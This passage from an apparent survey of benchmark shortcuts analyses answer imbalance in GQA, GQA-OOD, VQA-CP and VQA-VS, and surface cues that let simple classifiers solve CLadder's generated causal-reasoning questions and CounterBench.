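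The picture features did not help on comparison questions, and an imbalance in the answers may explain why a blind model does so well on them. *Describe, Don't Decide* (2026) tested current models on 326 questions from GQA's balanced data that compare the colour or material of two named objects. The answer is "yes" for only 41.7% of them, so always answering "no" would score 58.3%, about the same as the blind LSTM's 57.8% on all comparison questions. With 326 questions the margin of error is about 5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the excess of "no".

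*Cambrian-1* (Tong, Brown and colleagues, 2024) tested more recent models without the images. On GQA they scored nearly 40 points above random guessing, which Tong and colleagues took as a sign of strong language bias. The bias is real, but random guessing is a very low baseline. GQA has 1,878 possible answers, so a random guess at an open question is almost never right, and just giving the most frequent answer in each local group scores much higher. The blind LSTM of 2019 had already scored 41.1% overall, so the result doesn't show that newer models found new cues.

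Researchers still choose GQA for its balance. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026), a study of how models combine pictures and text, describes it as having reduced language bias and balanced answers. It is fair to call the bias reduced, but anyone who uses GQA to show that a model relies on the picture still needs a blind score, measured without the pictures, for the same questions.

### Why GQA keeps some of the bias

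Hudson and Manning could have made every group uniform by discarding many more questions, but they wanted the benchmark to reflect the real world, where red apples are more common than brown ones. They also argue that an educated guess is legitimate when a person or a model has nothing better to go on. For the same reason, they argue that an earlier benchmark, which deliberately gave the training and test questions different answer distributions, may unfairly penalise models for learning true facts about the data.

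This is sensible for a test of how well a model will do on ordinary photographs, where "red" is the best answer if an apple is half hidden in shadow. It is harder to defend for a test of whether a model looks at the picture, because a solver that always says "red" still answers correctly for 53% of the apples after step 2. GQA-OOD, a later reorganisation of the benchmark, scores the rare answers separately.

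GQA's scoring rules partly limit the effect of the bias. According to Stanford University's GQA evaluation page, developers may train on the unbalanced questions, but accuracy is measured only on the balanced test set. A model that learns the answer frequencies of the unbalanced questions will therefore answer "red" more often than is correct on the test.

Hudson and Manning also added measures that depend less on answer frequencies. *Consistency* uses the programs to find questions whose answers follow from one that the model has already answered correctly. For example, if a red apple is to the left of the white plate, the plate must be to the right of the apple. People scored 98.4%, MAC 81.6% and the blind LSTM 68.7%. *Plausibility* checks whether an answer is reasonable for the object, such as red or green for an apple. The blind LSTM scored 87.3% on it and MAC 84.5%, so a high plausibility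 score doesn't show that a model used the picture.

### Changing one word in a balanced question

In *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs*, Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021) tested whether models trained on GQA's balanced questions had learned the right skills. They wrote a program that changes one element of a question so that its answer changes too. For a photograph of a fence near a puddle, the program changes "Is there a fence near the puddle?" to "Is there a wall near the puddle?" and uses the scene graph to confirm that the new answer is "no".

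MAC's accuracy fell from 64.9% on the original questions to 51.5% on the changed ones. The accuracy of LXMERT, a stronger model, fell from 83.9% to 67.2%. Human accuracy fell only from 76.6% to 72.3%, mostly because of errors in the scene graphs.

When the program replaced "right" with "left" in questions such as "Is the boy to the right of the man?", MAC's accuracy fell from 71% to 38%. If MAC had ignored the direction, it would have given the same answer to both versions and got about 29% of the changed questions right, so it was not far from ignoring it. LXMERT's accuracy fell from 93% to 55%, whereas ignoring the direction would have given about 7%. LXMERT often took the direction into account, but much less reliably than its original score suggests.

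Bitton and colleagues then added 80,000 changed questions to the training data. On the changed test questions, MAC rose to 68.4% and LXMERT to 77.2%, with little loss on the original ones. They take this as evidence that the models became more robust, which may be partly true. But MAC now did better on the changed questions than on the original ones (64.4%), so it may also have learned some patterns of the program that changes the questions, which is itself a procedural generator. In the fence example, the program picks a replacement that appears nowhere in the scene graph, so a model could answer "no" without checking what is near the puddle.

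## The GQA-OOD critique of balanced answers

Hudson and Manning's smoothing still leaves "red" as the answer to 53% of the apple questions in the example above. In *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) argue that uneven answers like these make overall accuracy misleading. Frequent answers dominate the total, so a model can raise its score by guessing them instead of using the picture. Their benchmark, GQA-OOD, scores frequent and rare answers separately. OOD stands for "out of distribution", which here means that an answer is rare for its kind of question.

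GQA-OOD selects all its questions from GQA's balanced validation and test questions and leaves the training data unchanged, so the same trained model can be scored on both benchmarks.

### Dividing a group into head and tail

Kervadec and colleagues start from GQA's local groups, such as apple colours, and keep the lopsided ones. Groups differ in how many answers they have, so they divide each group's entropy by the highest value it could have:

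normalised entropy = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ* / log *d*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of answer *i* and *d* is the number of answers. The normalised entropy is 1 if all answers are equally common and approaches 0 as one answer becomes dominant. GQA-OOD keeps a group if its normalised entropy is below 0.9. Within the group, an answer belongs to the tail if its count is at most 1.2 times the average count per answer. Otherwise, it belongs to the head.

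After smoothing, the apple group has 318 questions with the answer "red", 132 with "green", 100 with "yellow" and 50 with "brown". Its entropy is 1.70 bits out of a possible 2, a ratio of 0.85, so the group is selected. The average count per answer is 150 and the cut-off is 180, so only "red" is in the head. A model that always answers "red" scores 53% overall, 100% on the head and 0% on the tail.

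In the validation data, the selected groups are a tenth of all local groups, but they contain 51,045 of the 132,062 questions. About a third of the questions in these groups have tail answers. The test data are much smaller, with 1,733 head questions and 1,063 tail questions.

Kervadec and colleagues say they set both thresholds empirically, and these choices affect which questions the benchmark tests. GQA-OOD leaves out a yes-or-no group in which "yes" is correct 65% of the time, because its normalised entropy is 0.93. Always answering "yes" in that group would still score 15 points above chance. The tail can also contain fairly common answers. If the apple counts were 300, 170, 80 and 50, the second colour would be in the tail even though it is correct for 28% of the questions.

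The selected groups in the test data are also small, with about six questions each on average, so a group can count as lopsided by chance. If six apples take their colours at random from four equally common ones, they split three, one, one and one about 12% of the time. That split has a normalised entropy of just under 0.9, so the group would count as lopsided. If Kervadec and colleagues counted answers within the test data, as they seem to have done, some of their tail answers are not really rare.

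### Scores on the head and the tail

The table shows test results for two blind baselines and three of the five models that Kervadec and colleagues tested with the pictures. UpDn, a widely used model, picks out objects in the picture and weights them by their relevance to the question. BAN4 works similarly, and LXMERT had the highest scores.

| Model | Head | Tail | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
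| Most frequent answer in the global group | 24.1% | 17.8% | 6.3 |
| Blind LSTM | 34.8% | 24.0% | 10.8 |
| UpDn | 49.1% | 42.1% | 7.0 |
| BAN4 | 51.9% | 47.2% | 4.7 |
| LXMERT | 57.7% | 49.8% | 7.9 |

The first baseline gives the same answer to every question in a global group, for instance the same colour for every object. It gets some tail questions right because that colour is sometimes rare for the object asked about.

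Kervadec and colleagues write that models fail dramatically on rare answers, which seems too strong for a loss of 8 points. With this many questions, the difference between head and tail has a margin of error of almost 4 points, and more if we account for the questions sharing 388 pictures. LXMERT's loss is clearly real, but BAN4's might not be. The claim has stronger support on the validation data, where accuracy fell to about 30 points below the overall score as Kervadec and colleagues lowered the cut-off to keep only increasingly rare answers.

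The GQA-OOD paper checks that tail accuracy measures what it is meant to by comparing UpDn trained on GQA's balanced questions with UpDn trained on the raw, unbalanced ones. Because the raw set is ten times larger, the paper splits it into ten parts and averages the results.

| Trained on | Overall | Tail, usual cut-off | Tail, lower cut-off | Tail, lowest cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
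| Balanced questions | 60.7% | 45.4% | 33.8% | 24.6% |
| Unbalanced questions | 59.8% | 41.9% | 29.5% | 18.3% |
| Relative change | −1.4% | −7.7% | −12.9% | −25.7% |

The relative changes look larger than the differences in points, which grow from 0.9 to 6.3, but the pattern is clear in both. The change in training barely affects overall accuracy but greatly reduces accuracy on the rarest answers. It is less clear that the second model guesses more, because a sample of raw questions also contains fewer brown apples, so the model had less practice at recognising them.

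### VQA-CP and how methods exploited it

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) had already tried a more drastic remedy in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*. Their benchmark, VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), redistributes VQA's human-written questions so that each type of question has different answers in training and in the test. They grouped questions that share their first few words and their answer, so "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" are in one group if both answers are "white". They then put each group entirely in training or entirely in the test. If a model learns in training to answer "white" to questions starting "What color is the", that answer will be wrong for every such question in the test.

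Always giving the most frequent training answer should therefore score zero. It scored 8.8% on VQA-CP v2 because annotators sometimes disagreed. An LSTM that saw only the questions fell from 43.0% on the original split to 16.0% on VQA-CP v2, and the winner of the 2016 VQA competition fell from 59.7% to 36.3%.

Anyone who knows about this design can easily exploit it. If nearly all training answers to one kind of question are "no", nearly all the test answers must be "yes". In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2020) wrote a program that uses only a question's opening words to pick a random answer, favouring answers that were rare in training. It scored 83% on yes-or-no questions and 49% on number questions, higher than every published method in their comparison. On questions held out from the training data, it scored 55% and 11%.

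They found that most published methods relied on this reversal, whether or not their designers intended it. VQA-CP has no validation set, so developers commonly tuned their methods on the test questions, which favours settings that reverse the training frequencies. Developers also measured ordinary accuracy on a second copy of the model, trained on the original VQA data. Answers in that data are more evenly distributed, so a method that reverses their frequencies loses little accuracy.

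One method from Teney and colleagues trains UpDn to give the correct answer a low score when the question comes with a random picture. This raised accuracy on the VQA-CP test from 38.8% to 55.4%, but lowered the same model's accuracy on held-out training questions from 64.7% to 54.2%. When the model was retrained on the original data, the loss appeared to be under 3 points. Teney and colleagues therefore recommend scoring one trained model on both kinds of question. They also recommend leaving yes-or-no and number questions out of the analysis because they are easy to game.

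GQA-OOD avoids most of this. Developers train on the usual GQA questions, tune on a validation set with its own tail, and score the same model on both the head and the tail.

### Bias-reduction methods on GQA-OOD

Kervadec and colleagues then tested three methods that others had developed for VQA-CP, adding each to UpDn. All three use an estimate of the answer from the question alone during training and drop it for the test. RUBi adds a branch whose only input is the question, and gives less weight to training questions this branch can answer. BP combines the answer frequencies for each kind of question with the model's prediction, so the model has to learn what the frequencies don't supply. LM is a version of BP in which the model controls how much weight the frequencies get.

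| Method | VQA-CP, version 2 | GQA-OOD head | GQA-OOD tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UpDn alone | 40.1% | 49.1% | 42.1% |
| with RUBi | 44.2% | 40.8% | 35.7% |
| with LM | 52.0% | 35.9% | 32.2% |
| with BP | 39.9% | 34.5% | 30.8% |

RUBi and LM did well on VQA-CP, and BP made no difference there. All three lowered tail accuracy on GQA-OOD, which they should have raised. They narrowed the gap between head and tail accuracy from 7 points to between 4 and 5, but only because head accuracy fell even further. A small gap is therefore a bad target by itself, since a model can reach it by getting worse at common answers. When Kervadec and colleagues kept RUBi's question-only branch during testing, tail accuracy went back up to 42.1%.

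Gains on VQA-CP didn't carry over in later experiments either, but the results differ on how much harm the methods do. In *General Greedy De-bias Learning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) got 41.7% on the tail with RUBi and 42.7% without it, a far smaller loss than in the earlier experiments. Versions of RUBi built on GQA's global or local groups fell much further, to 6.6% and 17.5% respectively. Han and colleagues suggest that the biases are less obvious here because GQA's training questions are already balanced. If so, a method that discounts strong regularities has little to correct.

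In *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) compared seven methods by the average of head and tail accuracy. Ordinary training scored 44.8%. The five methods that require bias labels scored between 24.1% and 39.3%, and the two that don't scored 45.1% and 46.9%. These are single runs, so the small gains mean little, but the losses are large. The training data have 133,328 local groups, so it isn't obvious what the label should be.

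### Guessing, or failing to see?

A model can have a low tail score without ignoring the picture, because brown apples may be harder to recognise than red ones.

Kervadec and colleagues trained a small model on the true objects, attributes and relations from the scene graphs instead of the photographs. Its accuracy barely changed as they narrowed the tail to rarer answers, while every other model's fell. They interpret this as evidence that a model with perfect visual input learns to reason with much less dependence on answer frequencies. The result does show that questions with rare answers don't need harder reasoning. But it can't show whether the other models fail because they misperceive the image or because they guess, since a model given the scene's true contents has no misperceptions and no need to guess.

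In practice the two go together. Suppose a model sees the right colour of an apple 60% of the time and otherwise sees each of the three wrong colours equally often. If it reports what it sees, it scores 60% on every colour. Now consider the apples that look brown to it. About 42 of the 318 red ones do, but only 30 of the 50 brown ones, so "red" is the better answer even then. With that one change, the scores become:

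| Strategy | Overall | Head | Tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report the colour it sees | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Answer "red" when it sees brown | 62% | 73% | 49% |

The second model uses every picture, but the gap between its head and tail scores is still three times LXMERT's. The example also supports the original complaint, since never answering "brown" raises the model's overall accuracy.

LXMERT wrongly gave a head answer to 25% of the tail questions, and to 42% when the tail contained only the rarest answers. Some of these errors would happen without guessing, as when a brown apple looks red. Kervadec and colleagues also label rare, correct answers as "reasoning", but a blind model that got a rare answer right by luck would get the same label.

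*Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich, Putze and Schultz, 2023) provides better evidence that guessing matters. It uses a version of GQA that other researchers had rearranged in the manner of VQA-CP. UpDn scored 51.4% on ordinary test questions and 30.8% on those with shifted answers. VLR, which looks up its answer by following a sequence of explicit steps, scored 55.6% and 56.4%. Both models used the same object detector, so the detector alone can't explain UpDn's drop. The question remains open for GQA-OOD, because the rearrangement makes answers rare through how it assigns questions, whereas a brown apple is rare in the world and may be harder to recognize for that reason.

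Skewed training answers can also damage a model's perception. In *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias*, Zhao and Jiang (2026) examined UpDn after training it on VQA-CP, where "2" is far more common than "1" among the training answers to counting questions. One internal value changed steadily with the number of objects in the picture, except that "2" was out of order. After training on the original, more balanced VQA data, the numbers were in the right order. They traced the disorder to the image features, not the question features, so a probe that uses only the question would miss it.

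### Answers that are rare in other respects

An answer is rare only relative to some way of grouping the questions. VQA-CP groups them by their opening words, and GQA-OOD by answer type and subject. A model could pass both tests and still answer "tennis" whenever the image shows a racket.

In *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022), Si, Meng and colleagues built VQA-VS to cover more cases. They grouped the human-written VQA questions in nine ways, using the opening words, a keyword, an object in the picture, and combinations of these. The keyword is the word in the question most strongly associated with the answer, such as "banana" for "yellow". For each grouping, they applied the two GQA-OOD thresholds, 0.9 and 1.2, and used the tail as a separate test.

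| Model | VQA-CP, version 2 | Ordinary VQA-VS test | Average of the nine tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UpDn | 41.6% | 65.2% | 46.8% |
| UpDn with LMH | 52.0% | 56.9% | 45.9% |
| UpDn with SSL | 57.6% | 64.8% | 45.6% |
| LXMERT | 47.2% | 72.2% | 53.7% |

LMH is LM with an added penalty that stops the model from ignoring the frequencies, and SSL uses an extra training task to even out the data. Both do well on VQA-CP, but on GQA-OOD neither helps on average. LMH beat plain UpDn on three of the nine tails, each time by less than a point. LXMERT, which was pretrained on about nine million image-text pairs, beat UpDn on all nine.

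Si and colleagues conclude that the models learned all nine shortcuts, since every model scored lower on every tail than on the ordinary test. The data don't fully support this conclusion, because the tails overlap. For example, 79% of the questions in the opening-words tail are also in the objects tail, so a single shortcut could lower several scores. The doubt about perception also applies here. The evidence that LMH and SSL fail is stronger, because they start from the same model and are tested on the same questions.

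Si and colleagues also disagree with Kervadec and colleagues about validation. They argue that developers should tune only on ordinary questions, because in real use nobody knows in advance how the answers will shift. Their results suggest that this matters. SSL scored 0.2 points higher than UpDn when they chose the best version of each model on the shifted test questions, but 1.2 points lower when they chose on ordinary questions.

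### Use since 2025

Researchers still use VQA-CP despite the criticism. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) calls the two versions of VQA-CP the main benchmarks for studying bias in this field. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey, treats a drop in score on VQA-CP as a direct measure of shortcut learning. This overlooks Teney and colleagues' main finding that a method can avoid the drop by using a different shortcut.

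*QIRL* (2025) describes a method that raises UpDn's score on VQA-CP by 22 points. Most of this comes from gains of 47 points on yes-or-no questions and 40 on number questions, compared with 5 on all others. It scores 89% and 52% on the first two kinds, not far above the 83% and 49% of the program that picks reversed answers at random. QIRL also did slightly better than UpDn on the original VQA data, which is encouraging, but those scores don't show how the model trained on VQA-CP would do on ordinary questions.

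GQA-OOD is less widely used. Zhao and Jiang used it in October 2026, alongside both versions of VQA-CP, to test a new bias-reduction method. They concentrate on models trained on skewed data because they expect the huge training sets of current multimodal models to reduce such biases. Many developers test those current models on plain GQA, which *Revisiting Multi-Modal LLM Evaluation* (Lu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) lists among the most popular datasets for the purpose despite its known biases. These developers could report head and tail accuracy separately with almost no extra work, since GQA-OOD's questions are a subset of GQA's. But for a model that never trained on GQA, the split is informative only where GQA's answer frequencies resemble those in the model's own training data. The two are likely to agree that most apples are red, but unlikely to share a frequency that GQA's generator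 happened to produce.

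## Causal reasoning questions solved by surface rules: CLadder

CLadder is a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Zhijing Jin and colleagues released it in 2023 with 41,748 sample questions, and more than 20 other studies of language models have since used its data. In *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2024) called it perhaps the most advanced causal benchmark then available. Its questions contain only text, so testers can't check for shortcuts by hiding an image. Clarke and colleagues audited the program and found that a solver can often answer by comparing two numbers and ignoring most of the question.

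### What CLadder generates

CLadder is named after the "ladder of causation", a three-rung scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is about association, such as whether people who take a drug recover more often. The middle rung is about intervention, such as whether recovery would become more common if everyone took the drug. The top rung is about counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who took the drug would have recovered without it. CLadder has ten types of question spread over the three rungs.

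For each question, the program picks a story, a question type, a causal graph and a set of probabilities. In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The program computes the answer from the formal theory and uses templates to describe the graph, list some of the probabilities and then state the question.

Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *RE-IMAGINE*, work through an item about a married couple and an alarm clock. The husband's choice to set the alarm affects the wife's choice, and both affect whether it rings. The question gives the chance of ringing in each case:

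| | Wife doesn't set it | Wife sets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Husband doesn't set it | 8% | 54% |
| Husband sets it | 41% | 86% |

The wife sets the alarm 74% of the time if the husband doesn't, and 24% of the time if he does. The question is whether the husband makes the alarm more likely to ring, leaving aside his influence on his wife. The solution compares the two rows and weights the columns by what the wife does when the husband doesn't set the alarm:

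0.26 × (0.41 − 0.08) + 0.74 × (0.86 − 0.54) = 0.32

The result is positive, so the answer is "yes". A solver who noticed only that 41% is more than 8% would have given the same answer.

### Two numbers and one word

The clearest shortcut is in questions about the *average treatment effect*, which is the difference in an outcome's probability between giving everyone the treatment and giving it to no one. Many of these questions state the probability of the outcome without the treatment, then with it, and ask either whether the treatment would increase the outcome's chance or whether it would decrease it. A solver can answer by comparing the first two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". When Clarke and colleagues plotted the first number against the second for each wording, a straight line separated the "yes" answers from the "no" answers almost perfectly.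 Nearly the same pattern appears in questions about the effect on people who received the treatment. Some of the plotted questions give seven probabilities, but the rule uses only the first two.

Comparing the two numbers is sometimes the correct method. If nothing affects both the treatment and the outcome, the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people is the effect of the treatment. The causal part of the problem is checking whether that condition holds, and the rule omits this check.

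Suppose half of all patients have a severe illness and half have a mild one. The treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.1 in both groups:

| | Untreated | Treated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe illness | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Mild illness | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Doctors mostly treat the severe cases, so only 10% of treated patients have the mild illness, compared with 90% of untreated patients. The overall recovery rates are:

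- treated: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27
- untreated: 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.73

A solver who compares these two numbers will conclude that the treatment is harmful. Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, give the standard correction, known as back-door adjustment:

P(recovery | do(treatment)) = Σ P(recovery | treatment, severity) × P(severity)

The sum runs over the two severities, and "do" means that everyone gets the treatment, regardless of whom the doctors would have chosen. The sum therefore weights each severity by its share of all patients instead of its share of treated patients. This gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 with the treatment and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45 without it. The treatment raises the recovery rate by 0.1, although the raw rate is 0.46 lower for treated patients than for untreated ones.

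The rule could hardly work so well if CLadder had many questions like this one. Random probabilities probably rarely produce a common cause strong enough to reverse the comparison. The order of the numbers may also help. If a question listed the table's four rates row by row, the first two would be 0.1 and 0.2, and the rule would give the right answer without any adjustment.

Clarke and colleagues found other shortcuts in the generator's code. In *collider bias* questions, two unrelated causes share an effect, and the question asks whether one cause affects the other. The answer is always "no", or always "yes" if the question asks whether the first cause does *not* affect the second. The text also states a correlation, but the program never uses it to compute the answer. Other question types use the same graph, and their treatment effect is also zero whatever the probabilities are. Someone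 can infer this from the graph by causal reasoning, but a model could also learn it as a fixed response.

The stories can also reveal the answers. In the easy version of the data, the causes in each of the 37 realistic stories consistently work in the same direction, so knowing the story is often enough to predict the answer. The hard version reverses the directions. Yang and colleagues had worried that models might answer from what they already knew about such stories. This doesn't seem to be the main problem for at least one strong model, GPT-5.5 with reasoning, which scored 94.2% on the easy version, 94.5% on the hard one, and 95.2% on questions whose causes defy common sense.

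### What simple models learn from the text

Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and trained a random forest on features of the text. The features include the question's length, the first, second and last probabilities, comparisons and products of those probabilities, and whether words or phrases such as "decrease" or "instead of" occur. None describes the causal graph. The forest scored 87% in cross-validation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84% when it answered directly and 94% when it reasoned first.

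Some of the forest's success does not come from shortcuts. It scored 90% on CLadder's correlation questions, which ask only whether two things go together, so comparing two probabilities is close to the intended method.

They also fine-tuned four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on CLadder's public sample. Before training, the models scored between 52% and 64% on the new questions. All four exceeded 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000. The training used only the final answers, so it didn't teach the models to write out a calculation. The smallest model also improved about as fast as the largest, which Clarke and colleagues wouldn't expect if the models were learning to reason. This is some evidence that the models learned a shortcut, but they also outscored the forest, so they learned something its features don't capture, which could be a subtler cue or part of the real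 method.

Pacchiardi and colleagues had found much less evidence that surface rules could solve CLadder. In 2024 they tested 19 benchmarks with classifiers that mostly used single words and pairs of adjacent words. On nine of the benchmarks, kappa was above 0.2, their threshold for a detectable link between these features and the correct answers. According to Clarke and colleagues, CLadder was among the least susceptible.

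Both findings can be right. A word classifier treats "27%" and "73%" as unrelated words and has no information about which is larger or which comes first. It also gives each word a fixed weight for or against "yes", but "decrease" should count towards "yes" when the second number is smaller and towards "no" when it is larger. The forest received both the comparison and the wording as features, and its decision trees can combine them. A low score from a word classifier therefore rules out only the cues that word counts can express.

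### Deleting what a solver should need

The forest's score shows that CLadder contains cues, but not whether commercial models use them. Pacchiardi and colleagues called their evidence on this inconclusive, partly because the questions a word classifier gets right may be easier. To test whether the models use the cues, Clarke and colleagues deleted parts of the questions.

Researchers deleted the background conditions from CLadder's questions, then the description of the causal graph, and then both. Without these, the formal theory doesn't give a unique answer. Yet the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

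This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a capable model can often reconstruct the graph. The alarm question gives the chance that the alarm rings for each combination of the couple's choices, and the chance that the wife sets it for each choice by the husband. A model could guess from these numbers that the husband affects the wife and that both affect the alarm. The question also mentions the effect "through wife". Without such hints, a model could assume the usual graph for that type of question and often be right.

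Clarke and colleagues then deleted the first probability, the second, or all the probabilities and other given facts. Accuracy stayed 11 to 21 points above the 50% they expected.

When only one number is missing, a solver who knows nothing about CLadder should still guess right more than 50% of the time. Suppose the two probabilities are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the solver sees only the second. If it is 0.9, the missing number is smaller with probability 0.9, so the best guess is that the treatment increases the chance. Averaged over all values, this strategy is right 75% of the time. About 14% of the questions concern collider bias or deterministic rules, so their answers don't depend on any probability.

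A score well above 50% is harder to explain when all the given facts are missing, though a model might still guess from common sense that, for example, setting an alarm makes it more likely to ring.

A fairer test allows "not enough information" as an answer. Chen, Chen and Lu built one for their own dataset, CauGym, by removing two necessary facts from each question and telling models to report missing information. A 14-billion-parameter model did so 51.9% of the time before reinforcement learning on complete questions from a similar generator, and 86.5% of the time after. The test would still need to include complete questions, because a model that always reported missing information would score 100% on incomplete ones alone.

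Clarke and colleagues also deleted single tokens from questions about overall probabilities. They ran each complete question and each shortened version 100 times on GPT-5.2. The model answered one question correctly every time, but almost never after they removed "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question, it was right only 8% of the time, and removing any one of many tokens raised this to almost 100%.

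They take this as a strong sign that the model relies on superficial patterns. It does show that GPT-5.2 wasn't solving these questions reliably, but a rule about numbers and phrases such as "increase" wouldn't depend on the word "hard" either. The model may just have been guessing the result of a calculation it had no chance to write out. GPT-5.2 scored 75% on this type of question when answering directly and 99% with reasoning, and 8% accuracy on a question fits the first figure much better.

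### The same models on CounterBench

A model that can reason about causes should also do well on similar questions from another program. Clarke and colleagues used the 1,200 yes-or-no questions in *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which describe chains of events with made-up names. A short example would be: "Vank causes Praf, and Praf causes Scud. Would Scud occur if Vank didn't?" The real questions involve five to nine events. "Yes" and "no" are equally common within each question type and difficulty level. Two doctoral students averaged 97.75% on a sample of 200 questions.

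The commercial models tested, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest scored 79.1%. Clarke and colleagues conclude that high performance on CLadder doesn't generalise.

The models' low scores may have more to do with the prompt, which asked for a one-word answer. In the original CounterBench experiments, GPT-4o scored 52.8% with a plain prompt, 75.8% when told to extract the graph and formalise the question, and 89.4% with a longer prompt that added worked examples and a final check. Several other models scored exactly 50% on some question types because they gave the same answer to every question.

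The results for newer reasoning models are especially puzzling. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 50.3% on CounterBench but 94.0% on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, which also ask what would happen under fixed rules if an event had not occurred. Before concluding from the CounterBench score that the model can't follow such rules, a tester should check how often it answered "yes" there and read some of its reasoning.

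The forest's 79.1% suggests that CounterBench has surface cues of its own. One possible cue is whether the rules contain "not" or "or". The published templates ask what would happen if some event did *not* occur. If all the rules have the form "A causes B" or "A and B together cause C", nothing that depends on the missing event can happen, so the answer is "no". An outcome that depends on the event can have the answer "yes" only if at least one rule contains "not" or "or", as in "not Druk causes Plog". The presence of "or" is one of the forest's features, although other features may have mattered more.

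It is also unclear which benchmark the forest was trained on. Clarke and colleagues say that it "transfers" to CounterBench, which suggests that they trained it on CLadder. But it scored only 48.6% on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, so it is odd that the same patterns would work on CounterBench. If they trained it on CounterBench questions instead, the result still shows that those questions contain cues, but it isn't evidence of transfer.

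The fine-tuned models provide clearer evidence of transfer. After training on 4,000 CLadder examples, the four open models improved from about 50% to between 59% and 72% on CounterBench, so some of what they learned is not specific to CLadder. The two benchmarks use very similar wording, so the gain could come from a shared cue, a better grasp of the format, or some real skill.

### Whether exposure explains the high scores

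Clarke and colleagues think commercial models most likely saw CLadder data in training and learned its patterns. The data has spread to many public repositories, and later models have scored higher, rising from slightly above chance to more than 90%. They also cite a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked. This makes exposure plausible, but they can't inspect the training data, and scores would also rise over time if models were getting better at reasoning.

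Their results for individual question types allow a better comparison. All three GPT models in this table used reasoning.

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Effect on the treated | 99.0% | 88.6% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Effect apart from a go-between (as in the alarm item) | 81.2% | 86.8% | 89.6% | 91.1% |
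| Collider bias | 100.0% | 58.6% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 88.9% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 91.7% | 94.7% | 93.5% |

Collider bias questions have the easiest pattern to learn, since the answer depends only on whether the question contains a "not". GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered a large share of these questions wrong, which suggests they hadn't learned the generator's patterns, though it isn't evidence of good causal reasoning either. On questions about the effect of treatment on the treated, all three models scored about 10 points below the forest, so they were not just comparing the first two numbers. They scored 89% to 94% on deterministic counterfactuals, where the forest found no pattern.

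Reasoning also raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 76.3% to 91.7%. Exposure alone can't explain the gain, because the model presumably had the same exposure with and without reasoning. Reasoning might help a model recall and apply a learned pattern, but comparing two numbers takes little reasoning.

These results are more consistent with models calculating their answers, usually correctly, than with models mainly repeating the generator's patterns. They don't show that the models check for common causes, because CLadder seems to have too few questions where checking would change the answer.

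Changing only one number in a question is a more direct test. Xu and colleagues added an assumption to CLadder questions that replaced one of the stated probabilities, and the accuracy of the best Phi, Llama and GPT models they tested fell by about 20%. A model that relied on the first numbers in the text would miss the replacement. But the extra sentence also makes the question harder, and the correct answer doesn't always change. In the alarm item, raising 8% to 25% lowers the result only from 0.32 to 0.28, so the answer stays "yes".

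One of the CauGym tests measures the missing skill more directly, because all its questions require back-door adjustment. Answers must give the size of the effect to four decimal places, so neither a lucky guess nor the direction of the raw difference is enough. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 86.5% after reinforcement learning, while DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model without this training, scored 40.7%. The smaller model may have learned when this kind of generated question calls for the adjustment formula, but it still had to put the right numbers into it.

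### Three ways forward

Clarke and colleagues suggest three remedies. The first is to build a generator so faithful to its subject that its questions contain only patterns that also hold in the real world. They doubt this is possible unless the questions come directly from real systems. The second is to keep the generator and its output private, as the organisers of an earlier causal inference competition did with some success.

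The third is to compare every language model with a simple model trained on the benchmark's public data. This takes the least work, and it works for benchmarks that are already public. The comparison is most useful when made separately for each question type. GPT-5.5 with reasoning beats the forest by 8 points overall, but it wins by 45 points on deterministic counterfactuals and loses by 10 points on the effect on the treated. The forest scores 96.8% on average treatment effects, so a model can show almost nothing on those questions beyond an ability to compare two numbers.

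## Logic problems whose statistics cannot be fully balanced

CLadder's shortcuts come mostly from choices its programmers could have made differently, but logic problems contain at least one cue that follows from logic itself and so appears under almost any sampling method. Zhang and colleagues studied this cue in SimpleLogic, a class of generated problems that can all be answered from the text alone.

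### One class of problems, two samplers

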